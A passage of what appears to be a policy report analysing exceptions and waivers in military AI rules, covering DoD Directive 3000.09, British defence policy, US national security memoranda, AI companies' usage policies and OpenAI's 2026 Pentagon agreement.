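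The measure on well-defined uses is firmer, and harder to reconcile with current American practice. Under it, testing should take place within a system's defined uses, but a general-purpose model that the military buys for "any lawful use" comes without them. The Pentagon could still comply by defining uses for each system that it builds on the model, but the unit that wants the system quickly would then have to do that work.

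Later texts kept the same vocabulary. The Blueprint for Action, from a 2024 summit in Seoul, calls for "appropriate human involvement" in the development and use of military AI. The A Coruña declaration of 2026 drew fewer signatories, but the drop alone does not show that the wording had become too weak or too strong.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can hold out for looser wording. The draft that the experts negotiated in 2024 and 2025 included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Context does matter, since a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea does not need the same supervision as a drone hunting people in a city. But time pressure is also part of the context, so a state could argue that very little control is appropriate in a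 fast-moving battle. An instrument could prevent this by defining "context" as the target, the place and the likely presence of civilians, and excluding how busy the operators are. The experts could still include such a definition under their new two-year mandate.

### Britain's defence policy

Britain's domestic policy uses much the same phrase. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can meet this requirement by supervising the system in real time, or by setting its limits beforehand and letting it run. A British commander can therefore use a fast defensive weapon without an exception to the policy.

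The policy sets out five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry also wants to bring "best in class" AI systems into service faster and intends its approach to "enable" their use more than constrain it, though it says it will not adopt AI for its own sake.

The detailed rules are in the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its cover note has the same two aims, calling on the ministry to embrace AI "at pace" and to assure Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence* summarises the main duties. Teams must ensure that a system performs reliably within its *operational design domain*, the conditions it was designed for, and must monitor it continuously. They must include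 AI-specific risks in the *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Suppliers must show that they are competent and show where their data came from.

These duties are more concrete than anything in the Political Declaration, but they can be changed or bypassed. JSP 936 is the ministry's own rule, not a statute, so ministers and officials can change it without a vote in Parliament. A system can also be used outside its design domain. For example, engineers might build and test a drone's recognition software for farmland in northern Europe, and a commander might then need it in a desert. The safety case would not cover that use. Unless someone has the authority to stop the move, the unit could use the drone there without supporting safety evidence and without anyone granting an exception. Continuous monitoring should reveal the problem, but only after the drone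 has begun operating in the desert.

Urgent purchases are also a likely source of pressure to delay or skip safety cases, which take time to write. *The UK's AI Principles*, a guide for people who develop defence AI, has a separate heading for "urgent capability requirements", the needs that cannot wait for the normal buying process. Postponing a safety case, for example until 60 days after a system is fielded, is safer than cancelling it, because the team still has to write down why the system is safe and might find a problem that would otherwise probably be discovered only through an accident.

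Britain's Ministry of Defence also publishes a corporate report on how it applies the directive. The report summarises the work of the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers, whose job is to implement the policy in their organisations. It gives outsiders more information than a list of principles would, but it is still the ministry's account of itself.

### Voluntary testing before release

In 2026 the White House also negotiated a testing arrangement with AI companies, which began with an executive order of 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs several departments to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily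 give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order forbids using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence.

The order sets no separate rule for military deployments. As a result, the 30-day period, which ends with a release to outside partners, may never begin for a model that a company builds only for the armed forces. The government, including the armed forces, also receives a covered model before anyone else does. Confidentiality and use restrictions apply during that period, but the order does not require the military to wait for the test results before using the model. The tests measure how well a model can hack, and a model that hacks poorly could still pick the wrong targets.

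The order contains no clause that expressly makes an exception for normal military operations or procedures. Neither do the Political Declaration's ten measures or the three state laws. California's contract exception comes closest, because a contract can incorporate such procedures.

In August the White House finalised the framework that followed the order, but it had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House had no plans to release the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies agreed to different treatment for military deployments. Press reports describe one exemption, for open models, which users can download and modify. In The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models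 before release*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that the country "still lacks a statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models.

Semafor's columnist defended some of the secrecy, arguing that knowledge of hacking tools is strategically valuable. That is a good reason to keep the tests classified, but not to keep the framework's scope secret. The White House could state whether a model must pass the tests before a military unit uses it without revealing to an enemy how the testers work.

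The independence of the testers is also in doubt. Staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department. The people assessing a model should not answer to the White House if the White House wants that model in military service quickly.

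Foreign testers, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, could provide a second opinion. But the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it has made sure American systems are secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Protecting American networks first is a reasonable aim, and the request may only mean a delay. However, American forces could adopt a model during that delay, before any British tester has seen it.

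## Waivers in US rules on autonomous weapons and national security AI

The Pentagon governs autonomy in weapons through Directive 3000.09, and presidents have issued separate orders on AI in national security. These rules exist to cover military work, so their drafters could not exempt the military altogether and mostly relied on waivers to handle urgent operations.

### Which weapons need senior review

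The latest public text of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and *semi-autonomous* ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A drone that an operator sends against one particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself and times its own attack, but a drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of vehicle does not count as a specific group.

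Autonomous weapons outside four exempt classes need approval from three senior officials before formal development, which begins once a programme has a preliminary design, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

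At the design stage, the officials check that the planned weapon will allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it will stop or request instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also check that operators have training, that someone will monitor the weapon in service, and that lawyers have finished their review.

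A programme office cannot avoid the review by calling its weapon a prototype, since under the directive any release for operational use is fielding. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

A modified weapon also falls outside its approval and needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials approved. The directive doesn't specify how large a change has to be, which matters for weapons that run on AI because a supplier that retrains a recognition model every month changes the algorithm every month. A service can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice, but the service itself submits weapons for review, so if it judges an update to be minor, the three officials may never hear of it. The update would still need testing to confirm that it had not degraded the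 weapon's critical safety features.

### The four exempt classes

The following weapons can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

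"Supervised" means an operator can step in and stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. Weapons in both supervised classes may select equipment, such as incoming missiles, as targets, but not people.

These exemptions already cover many of the emergencies that officials cite when they ask for more freedom. In Michael's example of having 90 seconds to bring down a hypersonic missile, a supervised interceptor protecting a base or a warship would need neither a review nor a waiver. It is less clear whether an interceptor protecting a city would be exempt, because the exemption is for "local defense" of installations and crewed platforms. Human Rights Watch, a critic of the directive, accepted that an exemption for defence against such attacks "may be legitimate".

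An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements. Pentagon guidance must require officials to document, before development and again before fielding, why the weapon belongs to an exempt class. Commanders may not use or modify it outside that class without senior approval. A ship's crew, for example, would need that approval before setting an anti-missile gun to target people ashore. The records stay inside the Pentagon, and the directive does not require anyone outside to check the classification.

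### The waiver for urgent military need

One sentence of the directive allows any of the four senior officials to ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". All four take part in the review at one or both stages, so one reviewer can ask the deputy to bypass the other two. This is a limited weakness, because the deputy, the department's second-ranking civilian, could probably settle a dispute among the reviewers anyway. A larger weakness is that the deputy does not have to give a reason, set an end date, require substitute safeguards or limit the waiver to a single weapon.

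The waiver applies only to the paragraph that requires senior approval and the section that describes the review. Several duties therefore survive it:

- Designers must still allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement.
- The service must still test the hardware and software rigorously and realistically, and test again after changes.
- Lawyers must still review the weapon under domestic and international law, including the law of war.
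- The service must still certify that operators have been trained.
- Commanders must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and use the weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and certification.

This long list makes the waiver much narrower than a general licence to ignore safety. But the senior review is the only step in the directive that requires someone to confirm, before a weapon is fielded, that the military service has carried out these duties. The testing section requires rigorous tests but does not state that they must be finished before fielding. That requirement comes from the review, in which officials must first verify the test results. Read literally, a waiver keeps the duty to test but removes the directive's deadline for testing.

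If a war begins when a military service has completed half of its tests on an autonomous drone, fielding the drone without a review or a waiver would breach the directive. With a waiver, the service could field the drone and argue that it is still complying because testing continues. Never finishing the tests would still be a breach, and other Pentagon rules on buying weapons may set their own deadline. The waiver also removes the requirement for a preliminary legal review before development, because only the waived section requires it.

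Some of the duties that remain after a waiver depend on work that is unfinished or understaffed. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy, whose unfinished tasks GAO counted in 2026, and makes the Chief Digital and AI Office responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. Military Times reported that officials from that office told GAO they were unlikely to fill vacant posts in its Responsible AI division during a restructuring. This work matters more after a waiver because the senior officials no longer check it.

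### A loophole or good governance

In 2023, Human Rights Watch objected to the waiver as part of a broader complaint that the directive bans no weapon outright. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets can go into service if senior officials approve it, and the deputy secretary can waive that approval. The group asked the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also wanted a law prohibiting weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control.

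The group also considered the remaining duties too vague. Neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate" level of human judgement is or who decides. The 2012 version required procedures to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, whereas the 2023 version asks for "sufficient confidence". Drafters also replaced "shall" with "will" throughout. A Pentagon official told campaigners that this change merely followed the department's style guide, which does tell drafters not to use "shall". The change to "sufficient confidence" may be more honest than lax, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will not fail. But it leaves more room to decide how much testing is enough, which matters more when no senior official reviews the decision.

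The Pentagon presented the same text as evidence of good governance. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapon system directive* quotes Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the directive, as saying that the department was committed to developing and using all its weapons "in a responsible and lawful manner", and calls the directive a demonstration of that commitment. In this account, every American weapon goes through extensive testing and oversight, and the directive adds a further review for autonomous ones. A waiver of that review would therefore leave an autonomous weapon subject to the same process as other weapons.

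That is a fair description of the waiver's legal effect, but the Pentagon created the additional review because it thought these weapons needed more than the usual process, and an urgent need does not make an autonomous weapon any easier to predict. The directive was never meant to keep such weapons out of service. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit developing or using them. Human Rights Watch criticised the directive for not being a ban, while the Pentagon presented it as a way to field weapons responsibly. The criticism of the waiver holds on either view, because a process for responsible fielding also needs a limit on how often officials may skip it.

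### No public record of use

There is no public record of a deputy secretary granting this waiver. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, which implies that none had needed a waiver. The Congressional Research Service said there were no known reviews because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

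After the directive was reissued, the Pentagon stopped giving even this much information. Its spokespeople repeatedly refused to say whether any particular weapon had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who directed the office that receives requests for review, said only that "lots of conversations" were under way about different systems. Another senior official told the outlet in August 2023 that the process had started but that the details were classified.

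The Pentagon refused to comment to DefenseScoop and gave no explicit reason. Its silence is consistent with no waivers or with many. Naming a weapon under review could expose a secret programme, but publishing the number of reviews and waivers each year would reveal very little. Under Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Congress now receives notice of waivers, but this does not make the waivers public.

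### The 2024 framework and the civilian memo

Most military and intelligence AI is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. President Biden tried to fill part of this gap on 24 October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and an accompanying framework for AI in *national security systems*, which are government computer systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar missions rather than routine administration such as payroll.

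The framework prohibited some uses, such as removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It required minimum practices for uses that it classed as "high-impact". An agency had to assess the expected benefits and risks, check the quality of the data, and test the system under realistic conditions. People who had not developed the system had to evaluate it. The agency also had to look for unlawful discrimination, train operators, guard against automation bias, keep people overseeing the system, and monitor it in use.

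An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of these practices for a specific use after a written assessment of the risks. The officer could do so if compliance might increase the risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, which is also the government's standard for classifying information as top secret.

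Waiving a requirement that would increase risk makes sense in any safety rule. For example, taking the only working missile-warning model offline for a month of tests could endanger more people than the model's flaws. The waiver for operations was the true operational exception, and its limits depended on what the chief AI officer considered "unacceptable" and "critical".

The Trump administration kept two of the three waiver grounds for civilian AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memo M-25-21. The memo covers the Pentagon's administrative software but not national security systems. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its impact and continue to monitor it. They must also train operators, provide human oversight and a way to appeal decisions, and consult users and the public. A chief AI officer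 may waive any of these practices for a specific system if compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

The Pentagon's waiver standard, "urgent military need," requires urgency, whereas the impediment to critical operations that justifies a civilian waiver could recur every month for years. But M-25-21 requires a written finding about one system in one context, and Directive 3000.09 requires no finding. The deputy secretary is more senior than a chief AI officer and probably better placed to refuse a waiver, since chief AI officers are also responsible under M-25-21 for promoting AI adoption in their agencies. The most important difference is that a civilian waiver can remove the testing requirement itself, while a Pentagon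 waiver removes only the senior officials' check that the testing took place.

| Question | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | 2024 framework (rescinded) | OMB M-25-21 (civilian AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | "Urgent military need", undefined | Greater risk to privacy, civil liberties or safety; unacceptable impediment to critical operations; exceptionally grave damage to national security | Greater overall risk to safety or rights; unacceptable impediment to critical operations |
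| Who decides? | Deputy secretary of defense, at the request of one of four senior officials | Agency's chief AI officer | Agency's chief AI officer |
| Which duties does it lift? | Senior review, before development, before fielding or both | One or more minimum practices, including testing | One or more minimum practices, including testing |
| For how long? | No limit in the directive | Revocable at any time | No fixed end, but the officer must reassess it if the use changes significantly |
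| What safeguards remain? | Testing, legal review, operator training, design for human judgement | Practices not waived, and the outright prohibitions | Practices not waived |
| Who learns of it? | Congressional defence committees, under a later law | Officials inside the executive branch | OMB, and the public through a summary |
| Who can check? | The committees, if they obtain the evidence | Officials inside the executive branch | OMB, and outsiders to the extent that the summary allows |

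The Department of Homeland Security has since adopted a looser version of the civilian test. According to MeriTalk, its chief AI officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons before waiving a requirement. MeriTalk mentions no requirement to find that compliance would increase risk or impede critical work. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21 still limits them for ordinary systems. But the department's directive also covers its national security systems, to which M-25-21 does not apply. The 2024 framework used to provide the government-wide policy for those systems.

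### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". This removed the 2024 framework, including its minimum practices and its waiver. Repeal goes further than a waiver because it lifts the requirement for every system at once and leaves no decisions to record. In May 2026, an agency needed a signed finding from its chief AI officer to skip an impact assessment. After the repeal, the government-wide rules for national security systems no longer required either the assessment or the finding, although an agency's own policies might.

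The president also ordered OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to issue a replacement policy within 90 days. It should "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". If the drafters follow the civilian memo closely, its minimum practices and its two grounds for a waiver could return to national security work, but the qualification would also allow them to drop either. The president ordered a classified annex by the same deadline, so outsiders may be unable to read some of the exceptions.

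The memorandum sets some general requirements. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously. Officials must draw up standard testing methods within 120 days. The memorandum's only explicit waiver concerns contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that the president "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum repeats that agencies must obey the law, which they already had to do. The framework also required specific steps, such as an independent evaluation, that could reveal a problem before it became a violation.

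In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations described NSPM-11 as placing accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. Commanders and agency heads will be accountable for unlawful surveillance or ideological bias in the AI they use. This makes sense for misuse that a commander can see, but it is less useful for software defects, which a commander is unlikely to notice without test results.

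The Pentagon must update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year, whereas it kept the 2012 version for about ten years without major changes. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and must follow the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The president did not say whether he considered the senior review one of those barriers, and he gave no instructions about its waiver.

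### An update nobody outside has seen

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on a *Washington Post* story. No revised text was public by early December either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the waiver has been kept, widened or removed.

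The rules may have changed even though no new text has been published. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how its forces choose targets, including a chapter that foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not release it, and the changes became known only in June, when Bloomberg reviewed a copy, as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported. The 2023 directive was cleared for public release, so a secret replacement would break with past practice.

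The only signs of what the new version might contain are indirect. Adevărul reported that at UN talks in Geneva in early September, American and Russian negotiators secured the removal of several provisions from a draft on lethal autonomous weapons, including requirements that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack and that weapons work predictably and safely. This is weak evidence about the directive, because a government may oppose an international rule and still keep a similar one for its own forces, but it does make a stricter directive look unlikely.

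Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Hegseth about the risks a week after the president signed the order. In *Final Gallego Letter Directive 3000.09* (2026), he argued that hasty fielding could harm the military's own operations. An adversary might manipulate a poorly tested weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians, and the host country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Losing a base may delay a force far longer than a review would have, which helps answer the claim that safeguards only slow a force down. Gallego requested replies by 26 June to six questions on subjects such as friendly fire and civilian harm, but none was about the waiver.

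The new version could also change how often officials need a waiver without changing the waiver clause itself. If the Pentagon exempted more classes of weapon from review, fewer weapons would need a waiver. Congress would then receive fewer notices, and the committees might mistake this for greater caution. Changing the definition of an autonomous weapon would have a similar effect. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. A Senate bill, covered in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would write the senior review into law.

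## Exceptions in AI companies' usage policies and military contracts

Companies that build AI models also set limits on their use, and military customers have obtained exceptions to these too. A *usage policy* is a company's published list of things that customers may not do with its models. In 2024 and 2025, four large American developers changed their policies to allow military work.

### How the policies opened up

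OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance a year later. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* covers both changes. Anthropic kept its general policy, but in June 2024 it announced contractual exceptions for selected government agencies. These allowed the agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, while the bans on designing weapons and malicious hacking still applied. Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, banned military uses, but in November 2024 the company announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use the models.

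Once a company deletes its rule against military use, nobody has to justify a particular military use. Meta's exemption depends on who the user is, so one army may use the same model in ways that another may not. Meta can do little to check how either army uses it, since a downloaded model runs on the user's own computers. Anthropic's exceptions were the narrowest, because they covered a few purposes and left everything else forbidden. They also gave the Pentagon the most grounds for complaint, because any new use meant going back to Anthropic. Michael had this burden in mind when he said that he could not foresee every exception his department would need.

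In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for military use. From then on, the most important terms were in documents the public could not read.

### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published principles for working with national security and law enforcement agencies. The company will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", or uses that evade the law or oversight. The accompanying announcement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), confirmed that the principles cover OpenAI's existing work for the Pentagon.

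The word "appropriate" is as flexible here as in the Political Declaration, but OpenAI explains what it means. People must make informed decisions about the conditions of a system's use, including the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints, but they need not approve every action the system takes. For example, an officer might send a drone to patrol ten kilometres of road for two hours and attack any rocket launcher it finds. Because the officer has chosen the target type, area and duration, the mission could satisfy the principles even though nobody approves the individual strike. Directive 3000.09 would class the same drone as autonomous. OpenAI would give the project the "heightened scrutiny" it reserves for software that performs critical targeting functions, but it doesn't rule such work out.

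The limit in OpenAI's July principles is looser than the one it announced in February, which was no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI describes the two as consistent. That is possible if the February limit is a stricter promise to one customer, but then the principles do not explain what that customer agreed to. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributed the flat ban to the July principles, but it appears only in the February announcement.

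The passage on surveillance is similarly qualified. It covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection and monitoring, so a programme that a government has authorised and constrained in some way may fall outside it. Other parts are firmer. OpenAI will not support using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, and the principles state that a human reviewer may be too busy or too trusting to exercise real judgement.

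OpenAI's principles contain no waiver for emergencies and name no official who could grant one. Instead, what they permit can change through interpretation. OpenAI compares the process to common law, in which decisions on particular projects build up into precedent. It has promised to share the precedents within the company, subject to secrecy rules, but not to publish them. Outsiders will therefore know the wording of the principles but not what OpenAI has decided they permit.

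OpenAI also wrote that its visibility into sensitive deployments "may appropriately be limited", and it looks to public bodies to fill the gap. In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced an initiative to give oversight bodies expertise and tools for examining government AI.

### The Pentagon agreement, phrase by phrase

OpenAI uses its principles to decide what to agree to, but it can insist only on what is in the contract. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The same day, the Pentagon moved against Anthropic for refusing to drop its two limits. OpenAI published the paragraphs it considered most relevant, though not the whole contract, and added to them on 2 March.

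The first phrase lets the military use the system "for all lawful purposes". Everything after it has to work as a limit on that permission.

The next requirement is that use be "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The reference to law repeats the first phrase. The armed forces decide what their operations require, so "operational requirements" restricts them only to what they say they need. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), by the founders of a legal start-up, interprets the phrase as whatever operations the department requires. Safety protocols might have some effect, but only "well-established" ones count, and safeguards for this kind of model are too new for many to qualify.

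The phrase could matter most when two of its parts, operational requirements and protocols, conflict. For example, a protocol might require a second analyst to check every target list that the model drafts. During a missile barrage, a unit might have only one analyst, and its commander might decide that operations require it to go ahead without the check. The published wording does not give either part priority, and the commander is present while OpenAI is not, so the commander's reading will prevail at least until the barrage is over.

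The military may not use OpenAI's model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control over a certain weapon, the ban does not apply to it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a softer requirement than human control, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. If a drone that had passed this review used OpenAI's model to choose its own targets, the Pentagon would have a good argument that it had complied with the ban. The word "independently" narrows the ban further, because officials could say that a model supervised by an operator is not directing weapons independently.

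A parallel phrase covers "other high-stakes decisions", and it too applies only where the same laws and policies already demand a human decision-maker's approval.

The agreement also requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo rigorous testing in realistic environments before deployment, per "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)". This is the only limit in the published text tied to a dated version of a rule.

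For intelligence work, the last paragraph requires compliance with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and with several surveillance laws and orders. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides, and called such terms "weasel words". The paragraph allows domestic law enforcement where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

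### The March amendment

The surveillance wording drew a public backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, and within days OpenAI announced new terms that bar the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban also covers deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The revised deal was still unsigned on 3 March, according to sources quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

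The sentence on purchased data is the strongest in the published agreement because it forbids something the law allows. American agencies may buy information about people from data brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse large amounts of this information could amount to mass surveillance, and that no law currently prevents this.

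The weak point in OpenAI's published limit on surveillance of Americans is the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks the model to look for smuggling networks in a purchased set of phone locations, and the answer includes the daily movements of 300 Americans, it is unclear whether that counts as surveillance of Americans. Tech Policy Press raised the same question about information on Americans that turns up incidentally in large datasets. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) noted that such a limit can depend on how officials describe a task instead of on what the system produces. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, suggested either defining surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or putting special controls on those results. OpenAI's published wording includes neither.

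Tillipman also examined the amendment's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", which may reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already prohibits. On the second reading, the sentence about purchased data would lose most of its value. The first reading fits the text better, because that sentence begins with "for the avoidance of doubt" and specifically names commercial data, but the Pentagon would be the first to interpret the amendment.

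### When the Pentagon rewrites its own policy

OpenAI says its limits would survive later changes to laws and policies because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the company had meant "applicable law" as the law at the time of signing. Such changes are a current concern because the president has ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09.

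Howard and Versweyveld think the published wording doesn't achieve this. They base part of their argument on court decisions. In 1871 an American railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the couple could no longer enforce the deal. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) involved savings banks whose agreements with regulators required them to comply with applicable statutes. Howard and Versweyveld read the decision as showing that such wording refers to the law as it changes over time.

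These cases weaken OpenAI's position less than the two founders suggest. The Mottleys wanted something that a later law prohibited, whereas OpenAI fears that a later policy will allow more. A looser policy would not stop the Pentagon from keeping a promise to do less, and customers routinely accept licence terms stricter than the law. In *Winstar*, the government was liable for breaking its promise even though Congress was free to change the rules. A contract could therefore hold the Pentagon to the 2023 directive, or at least make it pay damages for departing from it.

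Their argument from the text is much better. Contracts that freeze the law usually do so expressly, in a *freezing clause*, and OpenAI has published none. The ban on directing autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The sentence about testing has a date, but it begins with "Per" and may only describe the directive. The date is weak evidence of an intention to freeze anything, because "dtd" is an ordinary military way of citing a document. Mulligan's explanation is evidence of what one party intended, and a court would want to know whether the other party shared that intention.

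Several outside lawyers agreed with this reading. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsed an OpenAI employee's description of the safeguards as "window dressing". They were all judging excerpts of the contract. The rest could include a clause that freezes the policies in their current form, although OpenAI would have had good reason to publish it.

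| Limit in the published agreement | Where its content comes from | If the Pentagon loosens its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purposes only | The law in general | Unchanged, unless Congress also changes the law |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons | Law, regulation or policy that requires human control, undated | Shrinks with the policy |
| No high-stakes decisions that need human approval | The same undated sources | Shrinks with the policy |
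| Testing of weapon AI before deployment | Directive 3000.09 as of January 2023 | Holds if the sentence is a promise, but not if it is a description |
| No deliberate domestic surveillance | The amendment's own wording | Probably holds, subject to how officials read "deliberate" |

If the testing sentence is a promise, it also helps OpenAI when the directive hasn't been changed. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review, and with it the deadline for finishing tests. OpenAI's sentence requires testing "before deployment" and mentions no waiver. As a promise, it would hold the Pentagon to that deadline even in an emergency, whereas if it only describes the directive, the waiver would still apply.

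### Cloud, safeguards and cleared staff

OpenAI also replies that its limits do not depend on the contract's wording alone. It runs the models in the cloud and does not install them on *edge devices*, such as the computer inside a drone. It keeps "full discretion" over its *safety stack*, the technical safeguards around a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests and *classifiers* that screen its inputs and outputs. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are to stay involved. The company says this arrangement lets it verify for itself that nobody has crossed its limits.

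Cloud-only deployment is an obstacle to some weapons, such as drones that have to keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio, because they cannot reach the model without a connection. But a weapon with a reliable link could take instructions from a model in the cloud, so OpenAI's assertion that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment is true only of weapons that have to work offline. Cloud-only deployment also does not affect software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, which is how armed forces mostly use such models today.

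The safety stack is the most promising of the three because it can stop a forbidden use as it happens. Tillipman agreed that it may be the most meaningful protection, but asked which provision prevails if it blocks something that "all lawful purposes" would allow. In the short run, a blocked request stays blocked because OpenAI operates the software. Later, the Pentagon can take its work to a supplier that blocks less. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he hoped good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them", and predicted that at least one rival, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

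Altman also told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". This fits what is known of the cleared staff. The Intercept obtained a contract amendment dated 27 February, under which OpenAI's engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and may work in combat commands. These engineers might notice misuse, but helping a unit use a tool is a different task from policing how the unit uses it, and the two may be awkward to combine.

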